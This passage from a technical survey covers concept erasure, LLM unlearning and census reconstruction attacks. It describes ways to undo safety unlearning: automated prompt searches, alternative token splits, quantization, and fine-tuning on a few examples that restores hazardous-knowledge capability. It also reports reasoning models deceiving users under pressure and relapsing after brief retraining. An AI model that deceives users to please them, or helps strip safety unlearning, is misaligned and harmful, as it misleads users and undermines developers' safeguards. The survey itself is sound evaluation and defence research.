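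Only the loss beyond this limit depends on the method and the model. Some of that loss seems avoidable, since Obliviator kept much more occupation information in vectors from DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model than in vectors from BERT, at least when it had occupation labels.

### Giving the decoder the concept

Simai and colleagues keep the HSIC penalty but preserve information in a different way. Their encoder e turns a vector x into an edited vector, and a decoder d tries to rebuild x from the edited vector and the true concept label z. Training minimizes

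average of ‖x − d(e(x), z)‖² + λ × HSIC(e(X), Z),

where λ sets how much erasure counts relative to reconstruction. The decoder gets the concept for free, so the encoder can drop it without making reconstruction harder. Everything else has to pass through the edited vector. They argue that this preserves information better than Obliviator's approach of keeping HSIC with the original vectors high. HSIC with a fixed kernel changes when someone merely rescales a vector, although rescaling loses no information.

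Their theorem assumes that each vector comes from two independent ingredients, the concept Z and everything else, U, and that different combinations always give different vectors. If the decoder rebuilds X perfectly and R = e(X) is independent of Z, then

I(X; R) = H(X | Z) = H(U),

and no other deterministic edit that is independent of the concept keeps more information about X. The proof is short. R depends only on X, so

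I(X; R) = I(X, Z; R) = I(Z; R) + I(X; R | Z) = I(Z; R) + H(X | Z) − H(X | R, Z).

Independence makes the first term zero, and perfect reconstruction makes the last one zero.

The earlier edit of the four clusters meets both conditions. With gender coded as +1 for women and −1 for men, a decoder can recover the deleted second number by multiplying the first number by gender. The original vectors carry 2 bits and the edited ones keep 1. By the theorem, no deterministic edit that hides gender can keep more.

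The theorem assumes independence, so it guarantees how much information survives an ideal edit, but not that training produces one. Simai and colleagues say their guarantees describe representations that meet the two conditions for the whole population, whereas training uses finite samples and "is not guaranteed to reach the ideal population conditions".

The measured results are still the best so far on the biographies. With gender accuracy at about 56% on BERT's vectors, the edit kept occupation accuracy at about 74%, compared with 56% for Obliviator without occupation labels and 61% with them. On a small Llama model it kept 81%, but gender accuracy there was still about 63%, some nine points above chance. (Each figure comes from the best of five training runs, a rule that Simai and colleagues applied to every method.)

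### How close does training get?

Probes from other families were a little more accurate than the main one. On one set of tweets, where chance was 50.1%, a neural network predicted race with 52.9% accuracy, an SVM with 56.0% and a nearest-neighbour classifier with 57.3%.

Simai and colleagues also tested for independence directly. They computed HSIC on held-out tweets and compared it with its values after shuffling the race labels. For a perfect edit, this test would falsely indicate dependence in about one sample in 20. It never indicated dependence in samples of 1,000 tweets, but with samples of 5,000 it did so in 13 of 20 samples from one dataset and 10 of 20 from the other. The edited vectors are therefore not independent of race, although HSIC had fallen by a factor of at least 67. The remaining dependence is small and probably reveals little about any one author, but someone who compares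 thousands of tweets can detect it.

An edit can look complete when it is not. MiMiC is a steering method that gives two groups of vectors the same average and covariance. Simai and colleagues used it to hide whether a prompt was toxic from the internal states of the language model Qwen2.5-7B. New probes scored 71.3%, down from 86.8% and almost exactly the score possible from the prompt's topic alone. But MiMiC applies an invertible formula, and when the researchers undid it, probes scored 84.9%. Undoing the edit is a function of the edited vector, so it could not have raised the score if the edit had made the vector independent of toxicity.

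Using the edited vectors inside a language model is harder than probing them. A decoder can return them to the original format, and if it always receives the label "non-toxic", its outputs are independent of toxicity whenever the edited vectors are. But when Simai and colleagues put these outputs into Qwen at every step, the text became unusable. Its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the unedited model, rose from 3.4 to 2,807. They got fluent text by keeping the original state and adding only the difference between the decoder's "non-toxic" and "toxic" versions. This works as steering, but the theorem no longer applies because the original state is kept.

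### Density matching and manifold-constrained erasure

Two other methods keep the edited vectors closer to the original ones. Saillenfest and Lemberger use density matching, which trains a projection to make the groups' distributions as similar as possible. They measure similarity by the distance between the groups' average features under a Gaussian kernel, which for two groups is equivalent to HSIC up to a constant. A projection only deletes directions, so it leaves distances within the remaining space unchanged, and the user chooses how many directions to keep. Keeping fewer directions hides more of the concept but also removes more of the other information, which is why their strongest edit reduced occupation accuracy so much. Training may leave small differences between the groups' averages, so they offer a version that applies LEACE first.

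Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, start from the idea that real inputs produce vectors in only a small, curved part of the space, called a manifold, and that moving vectors off it damages other concepts. Their method trains a probe and moves each vector to weaken the probe's prediction, but only along directions in which nearby unedited vectors vary. It retrains the probe from scratch every eight rounds, since a new probe may find what the old one missed. They tested the method in 119 settings covering 13 language models and 40 attributes of face images. When preceded by some linear erasure, it left less of the concept than Obliviator did under the same limit on damage to other concepts.

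Avitan and colleagues' manifold-constrained erasure also has the practical advantage of keeping vectors at their original length, whereas Obliviator can return vectors of a different length, which do not fit back into the model. But their method targets a series of trained probes rather than independence itself, so the only evidence for it is that attacks have failed.

### Is perfect erasure impossible?

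In *Does Representation Intervention Really Identify Desired Concepts and Elicit Alignment?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) claim to prove that no useful edit can achieve independence. They score an edit r by its distortion, the mean squared distance between r(X) and X. By their theorem, if X carries any information about the concept, every edit that achieves independence either outputs a constant or has higher distortion than replacing every vector with the overall average. They conclude that perfect erasure must destroy everything else in the representation.

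The four clusters show that the theorem is false as stated. Replacing the second number in each vector with 0 achieves independence with a distortion of 1, whereas replacing every vector with the average, (0, 0), gives a distortion of 2.

The mistake is in one step of the proof in the May 2025 version. Yang and colleagues write that because r(X) is independent of the concept, "it is constant conditional on" the concept. But independence means only that r(X) has the same distribution in every group, and it can still vary within each group. In the example, the edited vector is (+1, 0) for half the women and (−1, 0) for the other half. The proof would work only if r(X) were uncorrelated with X within each group, which would rule out most edits that preserve anything useful.

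Simai and colleagues' theorem therefore holds, but only if U and Z are independent. If the content worth keeping is correlated with the concept, no edit can keep all of it and hide the concept completely, as in the skewed tweets. In a simulation, they gradually increased the correlation between one of three hidden quantities and the concept. Probes for the concept stayed at chance throughout, and the other two quantities remained almost fully recoverable, while the correlated one became harder to recover. So perfect erasure can still preserve much of the content when part of it is correlated with the concept.

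Yang and colleagues also report that several ways of editing representations failed to stop jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into answering harmful requests. The edits they tested were not designed to achieve independence, so no impossibility theorem is needed to explain this result. Independence may also be the wrong goal, because a model whose representations contained no information about whether a request was harmful could not refuse the harmful requests while answering the others.

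### What even a perfect edit leaves open

Independence at one layer does not guarantee that other vectors in the same model are independent of the concept. A language model computes a separate vector for each token (a word or part of a word), and its attention mechanism lets each position read from others. Simai and colleagues edited Qwen's final layer because later attention to unedited positions partly undid edits at earlier layers. Editing every position separately might not be enough, because vectors that are each independent of the concept can still reveal it together. Independence has no composition rule like that of differential privacy to limit this. To protect everything downstream, all the vectors at a layer would have to be jointly independent of the concept.

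The guarantee also covers only the label that the edit used. Random labelling errors do no harm in principle. If people mislabel 10% of biographies at random and the edited vectors are independent of the noisy labels, the vectors are also independent of the true labels, though estimation takes more data. Systematic errors are worse. For example, the race labels on the tweets record dialect, so an edit that hides them perfectly may still leave clues about the race of a Black author who writes in standard English. Akbari and colleagues list noisy labels as a problem they did not investigate.

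An edited representation that is independent of gender can stop being so when the data changes. In the four-cluster example, keeping only the first number hides gender because the second number is +1 for half of all people. If it were +1 for 80% of them, an attacker could guess gender correctly 80% of the time after the same edit. A company that fits an edit to biographies from one country therefore cannot assume that it will work on biographies from another.

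Finally, the class includes every function of the edited vector, but it excludes attackers who have access to the rest of the model. An attacker with the weights, for example, can read the layer before the edit or remove the edit.

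## Attackers who choose the inputs or retrain the weights

Few attackers are limited to changing the vectors at one layer. Someone using a chat window chooses the model's input, and someone with a downloaded copy can also retrain it. Developers mostly use unlearning to remove dangerous knowledge from a finished language model, but most published unlearning methods do badly against both kinds of attacker. The approaches that have held up longest under retraining are keeping the material out of the training data from the start and training a fresh model on the outputs of an unlearned one.

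### How RMU scrambles a topic

The best-known representation-based method is representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU). Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced it in 2024 together with a test of hazardous knowledge, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP). The test has more than 3,000 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. The questions are stand-ins for knowledge that would help someone build a weapon, chosen so that researchers could publish them safely. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25% on average.

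RMU needs a forget set of texts on the hazardous topic and a retain set of ordinary text. Let h(t) be the representation of token t at a chosen layer and h₀(t) its value before unlearning. Let u be a random vector, fixed in advance, and c a constant that sets its length. Training minimizes

average over the forget set of ‖h(t) − c·u‖² + α × average over the retain set of ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖²,

where α sets how much the retain set counts. The first term pushes every token of hazardous text towards the same meaningless vector, which leaves the later layers little to work with. The second keeps the representations of ordinary text where they were. In the original tests, RMU lowered a 7-billion-parameter model's score on the biology questions from about 64% to 31%, and cost it about one point on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge.

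A network can reach a low loss on both terms while keeping every fact in its weights, because it only has to recognize hazardous text and scramble it. The loss also doesn't measure what happens on inputs that resemble neither set, or what further training may do. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, a survey (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026), concludes that none of the method families it reviews makes a model equivalent to one trained without the forget set. It adds that most published evaluations assume an attacker who can only send prompts and read the answers.

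### An automated search for a revealing prompt

Even that attacker can automate the search for a question that recovers removed information, as Rybak, Batorski and colleagues (2026) did in *REBEL*. One language model writes variations on a question from the forget set, the unlearned model answers them, and each answer gets a score from 0 to 1 for how much of the removed information it contains. The next round builds on the variations that scored highest. The search is limited to five rounds and 4,220 prompts per question, and the model that writes the variations is freely available and has 7 billion parameters.

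They ran the search on TOFU, a benchmark of questions about 200 invented authors. Researchers train a model on all the authors, then try to make it forget some of them, here a tenth, who are covered by 400 questions (the forget set). All the methods in the table except RMU work on the model's answers. GradDiff raises the loss on the forget set while training normally on the rest, IdkDPO teaches the model to prefer "I don't know", and NPO and its simplified version SimNPO make the original answers less likely. The figures are the share of questions for which at least one answer revealed the removed information.

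| Method | Plain question | 1,000 sampled answers | Automated search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0% | 1.75% | 8.25% |
| RMU | 0.25% | 1.75% | 16.5% |
| IdkDPO | 0% | 4.75% | 22% |
| NPO | 4.75% | 18.75% | 36.25% |
| SimNPO | 2% | 45.25% | 60% |

With plain questions, RMU leaked one answer in 400, and SimNPO looked safer than NPO. The search got 66 answers from RMU and made NPO look safer than SimNPO.

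However, the model writing the prompts was given the removed answer, which a real attacker would not have, so its prompts could hint at that answer. The figures therefore measure how often some prompt leads the attacked model to the answer. This is useful to an auditor, but an attacker without the answer would probably succeed less often. Some of the correct answers may also not be recovered knowledge. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a model never trained on the removed authors still got a considerable portion of the TOFU answers right, perhaps because the invented authors resemble one another.

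I put less weight on the WMDP results, where the search succeeded on up to 93 of 100 biology questions. The score was the probability of the correct option, and a search that is given the correct option may be able to raise its probability even if the model has learned no biology. The six methods in that test did not include RMU.

### Other ways to split the same text

A language model processes text as tokens, and its vocabulary usually allows many ways to split the same string. The word "unlearning" might be "un" and "learning", or "unl", "earn" and "ing". Standard software always picks the same split, and developers fit their edits to that split. Someone who runs a downloaded model can feed it a different one.

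*The Tokens Remember* (Baser, Nawal and colleagues, 2026) tested six editing and unlearning techniques on five language models and found that 38.6% of alternative splits brought back the pre-edit answer. The attacker can run the released model and read its activations, but has no copy of the original model, has no training data and cannot train anything. With this access, the paper's method distinguished edited facts from untouched ones with an F1 score of 84.2% (a measure that penalizes both missed edits and false alarms). It also placed the original answer among its top five guesses 74.5% of the time. Detection is a problem even when reconstruction fails, because the attacker learns which facts somebody wanted to hide.

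These figures apply to techniques that first locate the parameters responsible for a fact and then change only those. Baser and colleagues left broader fine-tuning out of the main tests. It suppressed alternative splits more effectively but disturbed other facts 5.2 times as much. They also tried adding the splits that had bypassed the edit to the edit itself, which closed some of the gaps but again disturbed neighbouring facts. Covering every split this way is impossible because their number generally grows exponentially with the length of the text. A company that hosts its model can block the attack by splitting the text itself, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot.

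### Inferring the removed fact from related ones

An attacker can sometimes work out a removed fact from related facts that the model still states. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a developer who removes the fact that Mount Fuji is a volcano. If the model still answers correctly about the crater at the mountain's summit and about how craters form, an attacker can infer that it is a volcano.

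They define unlearning so that this counts as a failure. Let G be all the facts that the edited model holds, each with a level of confidence, and let f(G, e) measure how strongly a given attacker could infer the removed fact e from them. The edit achieves γ-knowledge unlearning if f(G, e) ≤ γ. Nobody can list everything a model has learned, so Wei and colleagues approximate G. They take candidate statements about the subject of the removed fact from a public knowledge base such as Wikidata and ask the model whether each is true. They keep those it affirms with enough confidence, then repeat the process for the people, places and things mentioned in them. A strong language model, checked against human experts, then judges whether the removed fact follows. The usual evaluations overestimated how well unlearning had worked compared with this test. Even related facts that the model held with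 low confidence could help the judge considerably.

This resembles the linkage attack on Governor Weld's hospital records, with Wikidata in place of the Cambridge voter list. Weld's diagnosis was still in the hospital data, but here the target fact may be gone from the model. A model retrained from scratch without the fact about Mount Fuji would also fail the test if its training data described the crater. The test is therefore a stricter standard than retraining, and failing it does not prove that the fact is still in the weights.

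Guarantees for unlearning usually exclude this attacker by assumption. Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) state the assumption explicitly in *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*. Their guarantee holds only if the attacker knows of no relationship that would allow inferences about the deleted records from the remaining ones. They call this "no known dependencies between forgotten and retained data" and write that it "pervades (often implicitly) all the literature on machine unlearning and data forgetting".

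K-anonymity needed a complete list of identifying columns, and unlearning needs a complete list of the remaining records that reveal something about the deleted ones. Suppose a woman has her medical record deleted but her identical twin's record stays. Anyone who knows they are twins can still learn about her inherited diseases. A developer might find most such links between personal records, but finding them all for facts about the world looks hopeless, because almost every fact has others that imply it or make it likely.

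*Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this matters using questions that reach a removed fact through six kinds of reasoning. For example, if the removed fact is a person's nationality, a chain question asks which continent their home country is on. An elimination question rules out the alternatives, and a backward question starts from a false consequence. The table shows the percentage by which unlearning reduced accuracy on each kind of question, relative to the original Llama-3.1-8B model, so 100 would be complete removal. Gradient ascent trains the model to make the forget set less likely, and the task-vector method subtracts the weight change caused by training on the unwanted material.

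| Method | Direct | Chain | Elimination | Backward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72.0 | 82.8 | 33.3 | 88.6 |
| NPO | 71.9 | 60.6 | 31.4 | 26.8 |
| Task vector | 59.0 | 63.5 | 34.9 | 27.6 |
| RMU | 22.0 | 33.0 | 81.3 | 10.6 |

Gradient ascent and NPO look equally good on direct questions but very different on backward ones. Elimination questions were the most effective, or nearly so, at getting past the first three methods, but RMU handled them best of these four kinds of question. An evaluator who used only one kind of indirect question could therefore rank the methods wrongly. Guessing may explain part of the pattern, since ruling out alternatives helps somewhat even when a model has lost the fact.

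A different attacker exploits the deletion process to cause damage. *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (Li, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker who chooses entities whose representations overlap with those of an unmentioned target, then files legitimate requests to delete them. Carrying out the requests correctly degrades what the model can say about the target. The attack leaks no secrets, so a test for recovered knowledge would not detect it.

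### What a little retraining brings back

People who have no interest in the removed facts can restore them by accident. To run a model on cheaper hardware, users often round its weights to fewer bits, which is called quantization. Unlearning methods tend to change weights only slightly, so as to protect the model's other abilities, and rounding can wipe out changes that small. Qian and colleagues looked at direct questions that Llama could no longer answer after unlearning. Rounding brought back 86% of the answers after gradient ascent, 82% after NPO and 59% after RMU. (In a larger model, Qwen3-32B, the figure for RMU was only 18%.)

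Deliberate fine-tuning needs very little data. In *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (2024), Łucki and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU model on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous topics, which restored most of the capability that RMU had removed. Those examples could not have taught the model any dangerous biology, so the knowledge must still have been in its weights.

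Deeb and Roger proposed a stricter test in the same year. The developer removes a set of facts, the attacker trains on most of them, and the evaluator asks only about the rest, which share as little information as possible with the others. The unlearning methods they tested performed badly, with recovery rates above 88%.

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, offer an explanation based on the geometry of representations. Vectors computed from the forget set vary much more along some directions than others. Let σ_k² be the variance along the k-th direction, counting from the largest. In Llama-3.1-8B, a few dominant directions account for nearly all the variance, and a long tail of minor ones accounts for the rest. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning moves the vectors mostly along the dominant directions, and that relearning often reverses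 more than 90% of that movement. It reverses much less of the movement along minor directions. By treating training as approximately linear, they derive the formula

share recovered after T steps ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ_k²·T),

where c is a constant. Suppose ten steps recover 90% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same ten steps recover only 2.3%, and reaching 90% takes a thousand. The intuition is that dominant directions carry patterns common to many texts, so training on any related text pulls them back. Minor directions carry details of particular texts, about which other texts give no consistent signal.

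Their defence removes the average and the dominant directions from each vector before computing the unlearning loss, so that unlearning acts more on the minor ones. They tested it with RMU and with MLP Breaking, which makes the outputs of some of the network's blocks as different from the originals as possible. They also combined it with CIR, an earlier technique that filters common patterns out of each weight update. The attack follows Deeb and Roger's design. It trains the model on 80% of the forget set for 100 passes and is scored by the best accuracy the model reaches on the remaining 20%.

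| Method | Cyber, before attack | Cyber, after | Biology, before attack | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 57.6% | – | 64.0% | – |
| RMU | 28.7% | 54.6% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + minor components | 28.8% | 53.9% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| RMU + CIR | 28.0% | 50.5% | 27.9% | 47.6% |
| RMU + CIR + minor components | 31.7% | 43.3% | 32.2% | 39.5% |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2% | 37.2% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
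| MLP Breaking + CIR + minor components | 25.9% | 31.6% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

The last row is close to the 25% expected from guessing, a large improvement on plain RMU. But adding only the new step to RMU does almost nothing, and much of the gain comes from CIR and the choice of MLP Breaking. A control experiment partly supports the explanation. When the researchers removed random directions rather than the dominant ones, accuracy on the cyber questions after the attack was 37.6%, compared with 31.6%. But targeting minor components is only one of several things that help, and it is not always the best. Replacing that step with sharpness-aware minimization, a general technique for finding weights that tolerate small changes, gave 28.5% on cyber and 31.4% on biology.

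Xiao and colleagues also tested an attacker who has the original model and trains the edited one to reproduce the original's activations. Accuracy reached only 28.7% on cyber and 28.0% on biology. On cyber, this attack was weaker than plain fine-tuning, despite the extra access. Someone with the original model would just use it, so this is best read as a stress test.

The more important limit is the amount of data. The cyber forget set has 203 questions with three short sentences each, and the attacker trained on fewer than 500 sentences. An attacker with a shelf of textbooks would have far more. Xiao and colleagues argue that even unlimited training on related text could not reliably restore the minor components, but they did not test nearly that much data. They also left jailbreak prompts and quantization for later work.

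*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026), which shares its main title with Wei and colleagues' study, introduces another defence, which trains the model against probes meant to read the removed knowledge from its hidden states. It reports better resistance to relearning and jailbreaks than existing methods. Elazar and Goldberg's experience with adversarial training is a reason to withhold judgement until the defence has been tested against probes that were not used in the training.

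### Removing a behaviour

Unlearning can also target a model's behavior. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets*, Tang and Khanna (2026) tried to stop two 32-billion-parameter reasoning models, QwQ and a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1, from deceiving users under pressure. They count an answer as deceptive if it contradicts the same model's answer to a neutral prompt. For example, QwQ answered correctly when asked neutrally where Concorde was assembled. When instructed to please the user, it restated the correct answer in its reasoning but then endorsed the user's wrong guess.

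The PACT method trains the model to briefly acknowledge pressure in its reasoning, set it aside, and then give its own honest answer. It also trains on harmless instructions so that the model keeps following them. On new questions, deception fell from 50.4% to 2.5% in the DeepSeek model and from 66.6% to 1.0% in QwQ.

Ten training steps on deceptive answers undid this. The table shows how often an automatic check flagged an answer as deceptive. The check is cruder than the audit that produced the figures above, so the numbers differ slightly.

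| Model | Original | After PACT | After ten steps on deceptive answers used in unlearning | After ten steps on deceptive answers to other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ | 71.1% | 2.9% | 59.3% | 71.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 63.1% | 6.8% | 78.6% | 77.7% |

The same amount of training made the original models deceptive on only 44% (QwQ) and 31% (DeepSeek) of the questions they had previously answered honestly, so much of the relapse is probably the old behaviour returning. Harmless training did not cause a relapse. After 100 steps of training on the models' own honest answers to related questions, deception rates in the versions that Tang and Khanna tested stayed at about 2% and 6%. The edit withstood harmless training better than RMU, which training on ten unrelated examples had largely reversed.

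They then tried to harden a closely related method by simulating 16 steps of the attack during unlearning. After ten steps of the real attack, deception was now only 4.0% in QwQ and 10.7% in the DeepSeek model. But the protection failed in QwQ after 25 examples, and tripling the attacker's learning rate brought deception back to 72.9% in QwQ and 49.5% in the DeepSeek model. The defence worked mainly against attackers much like the simulated one. It also reduced compliance with harmless system instructions from 94% to 71% in QwQ and from 82% to 45% in the DeepSeek model.

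### Models that never learned the material

Unlearning might fail because existing methods are crude or because fine-tuning is the wrong tool, and Lee and colleagues tested the second possibility in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025). They trained a model that had learned the unwanted material to imitate one that had never seen it. Judged by outputs, this is about the best result unlearning could aim for, but a few steps of fine-tuning still brought the capability back. A model can therefore keep a capability in its weights even when it behaves almost exactly like one that never learned it.

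Their remedy is to discard those weights and train a student network, starting from random weights, only on the outputs of the unlearned model. The student learns the behaviour in those outputs but not abilities that never show in them. A version that needs less compute starts from a copy of the unlearned model with noise added to its weights. More noise makes the student more robust but requires more training. At its strongest setting, this version resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data, while using 60% to 80% of the compute and labels for only 0.01% of the training data. Those results come from small language and arithmetic tasks, though the method also improved robustness on WMDP. If the unlearned model's answers still imply the removed fact, as many did in Qian and colleagues' tests, the student might learn it again.

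In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues intervened earlier, by filtering the training data. They removed text related to biological threats and then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch. The models resisted fine-tuning on such text for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, more than ten times what earlier defences applied after training had withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. Xiao and colleagues' attack on the cyber questions used about a million tokens, assuming an average of 20 per sentence, and repeated the same few hundred sentences. Tang and Khanna's attack took ten steps. The experiments differ too much for a precise ranking, but the filtered models withstood far more fine-tuning than either of these attacks used.

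Filtering works better because an attacker has little to recover and so must teach the model the subject almost from scratch. But it has to happen before the most compute-intensive part of training, so it cannot fix an existing model. It also does not protect against an attacker who supplies the information in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous material that appeared there, for example through a search tool.

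Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues' method is the only one here with a proof that covers fine-tuning. The developer first trains a base model on a version of the data protected by differential privacy or a randomized form of k-anonymity, then fine-tunes it on the real data for everyday use. When someone asks for deletion, the developer fine-tunes the base model again without that person's record. The new model depends on the deleted record only through the protected data, so anything an attacker does with its weights, including more training, is post-processing, which the proof covers. In tests on tables of personal data, attacks that tried to tell whether a deleted record had been used in training did about as well as guessing.

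The proof doesn't cover attackers who kept a copy of the model from before the deletion, which is a serious gap if the weights were public. It also protects individual records rather than whole topics. Because ε adds up across records, a hazardous subject spread over 10,000 documents with an ε of 1 each would have an ε of 10,000, which is too large to give meaningful protection.

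## Telling recovered information from information the attacker could get anyway

An attacker who gets a right answer out of an edited model might have got it without the model. To demonstrate a leak, an attack has to do better than the same attacker could have done without the protected data or model. Researchers often disagree about how well the attacker could have done without them, and the best-documented disagreement concerns the 2010 US census.

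Abowd, Adams and colleagues (2023), in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census*, give the example of Lincoln County, West Virginia, where 96.7% of people described themselves as White alone in the 2020 census. Anyone who knows that Jane Doe lives there can guess her race with 96.7% confidence, but the guess would be just as good if she had never filled in the form, so the published count has not leaked her answer.

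*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues, 2023) compares three ways to measure risk, using a medical analogy. Absolute risk is the probability that the attacker is right, like a patient's chance of dying within some number of months. A before-and-after comparison measures how much the release changed that probability. A counterfactual comparison compares the release with one made without the target's data, much as a clinical trial compares treated patients with patients on a placebo. Jane's absolute risk is 96.7%, but her counterfactual risk, which is the kind differential privacy limits, is close to zero.

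### Rebuilding the 2010 census from its tables

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census, many of them for single census blocks, which had 29 residents on average. To protect respondents, it swapped some households' records with those of similar households nearby and published only totals. It considered individual records too risky to release for any area with fewer than 100,000 people, yet it published tables for blocks with a single resident.

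Tables that small can be turned back into records. For one block in Yankton, South Dakota, one table shows just one White resident, another shows a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he is not Hispanic. For larger blocks, Abowd and colleagues wrote the totals from 34 sets of tables as equations and used software to find a list of residents, each with a block, sex, age, race and ethnicity, that satisfied all the equations.

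They then simulated an attacker trying to learn people's race and ethnicity. They matched the rebuilt records by block, sex and age to an outside file with names, and assigned each matched person the race and ethnicity in the rebuilt record. They used two outside files, one from commercial data brokers and one extracted from the Bureau's own confidential responses, to represent an attacker with excellent information. With the commercial file, they matched 166 million people and got 68 million right, a precision of 41.2%. With the Bureau's file, they matched 268 million and got 209 million right, or 77.9%. The commercial result was worse largely because only 37% of the brokers' records agreed with the census on block, sex and age group.

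The Bureau had released earlier versions of these results in court while defending its decision to use differential privacy for the 2020 census. Critics replied that the attack had revealed little or nothing.

### Do many reconstructions fit?

Muralidhar (2022), in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack*, objected that the tables fit an enormous number of reconstructions. One census tract in Wyoming had 13 Black, non-Hispanic men aged 25 to 29. The tables for the tract give their exact ages (one is 25, seven are 26, and so on), but the tables for each block give only the age group. The ages can be assigned to the 13 men in 13 × 792 × 10 × 3 = 308,880 ways. Muralidhar made ten reconstructions of all 338 men in that age group and matched each to a hypothetical outside file. On average, a pair of reconstructions gave the same identity to only 16% of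 the records.

Abowd and colleagues answer that the uncertainty is mostly about exact ages. If the attacker uses age groups, only one reconstruction fits in 70% of all inhabited blocks, which are home to 97 million people. Across the country, no two reconstructions can differ in more than 20.1% of the records. An attacker can work this out from the public tables alone, and so knows which blocks are certain. (The certainty is about the swapped records, which differ slightly from the real ones.)

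Muralidhar's own test supports this answer. In 26 of the Wyoming blocks, only one man was in the age group. The reconstructions never gave his record to anyone else, but they sometimes failed to match it because they got his exact age wrong. An attacker who matched by age group would have found him every time. The objection does hold for another block in the tract, where ten men of several races share the age group and the tables contain nothing to distinguish them. Nationally, 44% of people are the only person of their sex and age in their block.

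### Does a simple guess do as well?

Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, asked whether the attacker needed a reconstruction. He guessed each person's race and ethnicity by choosing the most common combination in their block. This requires only the person's address, and he reported an average precision of 75% for 98% of people. The Bureau's attack had reached 75% for 85% of people, and it also required their age and sex. For 11% of people, Francis's guess was practically certain because everyone in the block had the same race and ethnicity. The guesses worked equally well on 2010 data protected by the Bureau's new differentially private method. Francis concluded that the Bureau had measured privacy wrongly and that there was no compelling evidence that it had needed the new method.

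Jarmin and colleagues object that Francis grouped blocks by uniformity while the Bureau grouped them by size, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable. But when Abowd and colleagues ran the same kind of guess on the same people as their attack, it did about as well overall. The attack did better only among people who differ from their neighbours. The last two rows of the table cover people who are unique in their block by sex and age group, do not belong to the block's most common group, and live where only one reconstruction fits.

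| People | Outside file | Precision of the attack | Precision of the guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | Commercial | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Everyone | Bureau's own | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Unique and unlike their neighbours | Commercial | 95.4% | 3.3% |
| Unique and unlike their neighbours | Bureau's own | 95.2% | 2.5% |

The last row covers 3.4 million people. The attack found a match for 2.4 million of them, and 2.3 million of those matches were correct. The tables would have contained nothing to infer these people's race from if their own census responses had been left out.

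The comparison in the last two rows is somewhat unfair because it covers only people who differ from their neighbours, and the guess is always wrong for them. A real attacker doesn't know in advance who those people are. *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* (Abowd and Hawes, 2022) has figures for a fairer comparison. Among everyone who is unique by block, sex and age, whatever their race, the attack had a precision of 93.6% with the Bureau's own file. Guessing the block's most common group would have been right for about 82% of the people the attack matched. The attack's advantage is therefore about 12 points, which is much smaller than 93 but still substantial.

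Francis was therefore right that the overall precision showed almost no leak, but wrong to infer that the old protection was good enough. When Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 method to the 2010 data, precision for the people in the last row fell from 95.2% to 21.8%, compared with 20.2% for guessing at random in proportion to the groups in each block. Swapping half of all households would have left precision at 77.9%. The majority guess still works under the new method, as the Bureau intended, because that guess relies on what neighbours have in common.

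A baseline can also be too generous. Ruggles and Van Riper, two other critics, argued that random guesses about age and sex would match the census as well as the reconstruction did. Jarmin and colleagues point out that their test counted a guess as correct if it matched anyone in the block, and could count the same person repeatedly. Someone who guessed "50-year-old woman" every time would have scored 57%, although such women made up less than 1% of the population.

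### When the attack teaches the answer

Fine-tuning attacks on unlearned models raise the same question. If a model answers biology questions after being fine-tuned on biology texts, it may have learned the answers from those texts rather than recovered them.

In *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive*, Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained the language model Phi-1.5 on 100, 200 or 500 multiple-choice questions about some of the fictional authors in the TOFU benchmark, then tested it on questions about others. Phi-1.5 was released before these authors were invented, so it could not have known anything about the ones in the test questions, yet its accuracy rose significantly. The questions evidently share patterns that help with new ones, so a similar rise in an unlearned model need not come from surviving knowledge.

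They suspect that prompts can supply answers too. In an earlier attack, Łucki and colleagues found a 100-token string that made an unlearned model answer nearly 55% of about 1,300 hazardous biology questions correctly. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, such a string can carry about 1,500 bits, and specifying the answers to 55% of the questions takes about 1,430. The string therefore had room for the answers, but Łucki and colleagues optimized it on fewer than ten questions, so it is hard to see how it could have come to contain the answers to hundreds of others.

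In a follow-up experiment, Feng and colleagues trained a small Llama model on the test questions, optimized a string on that model using seven questions, and gave the string to the original Llama, whose accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. They attribute the rise to knowledge injected by the string, but the string may also have helped the model use what it already knew, so the experiment does not settle the matter.

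### Testing on facts the attacker was not given

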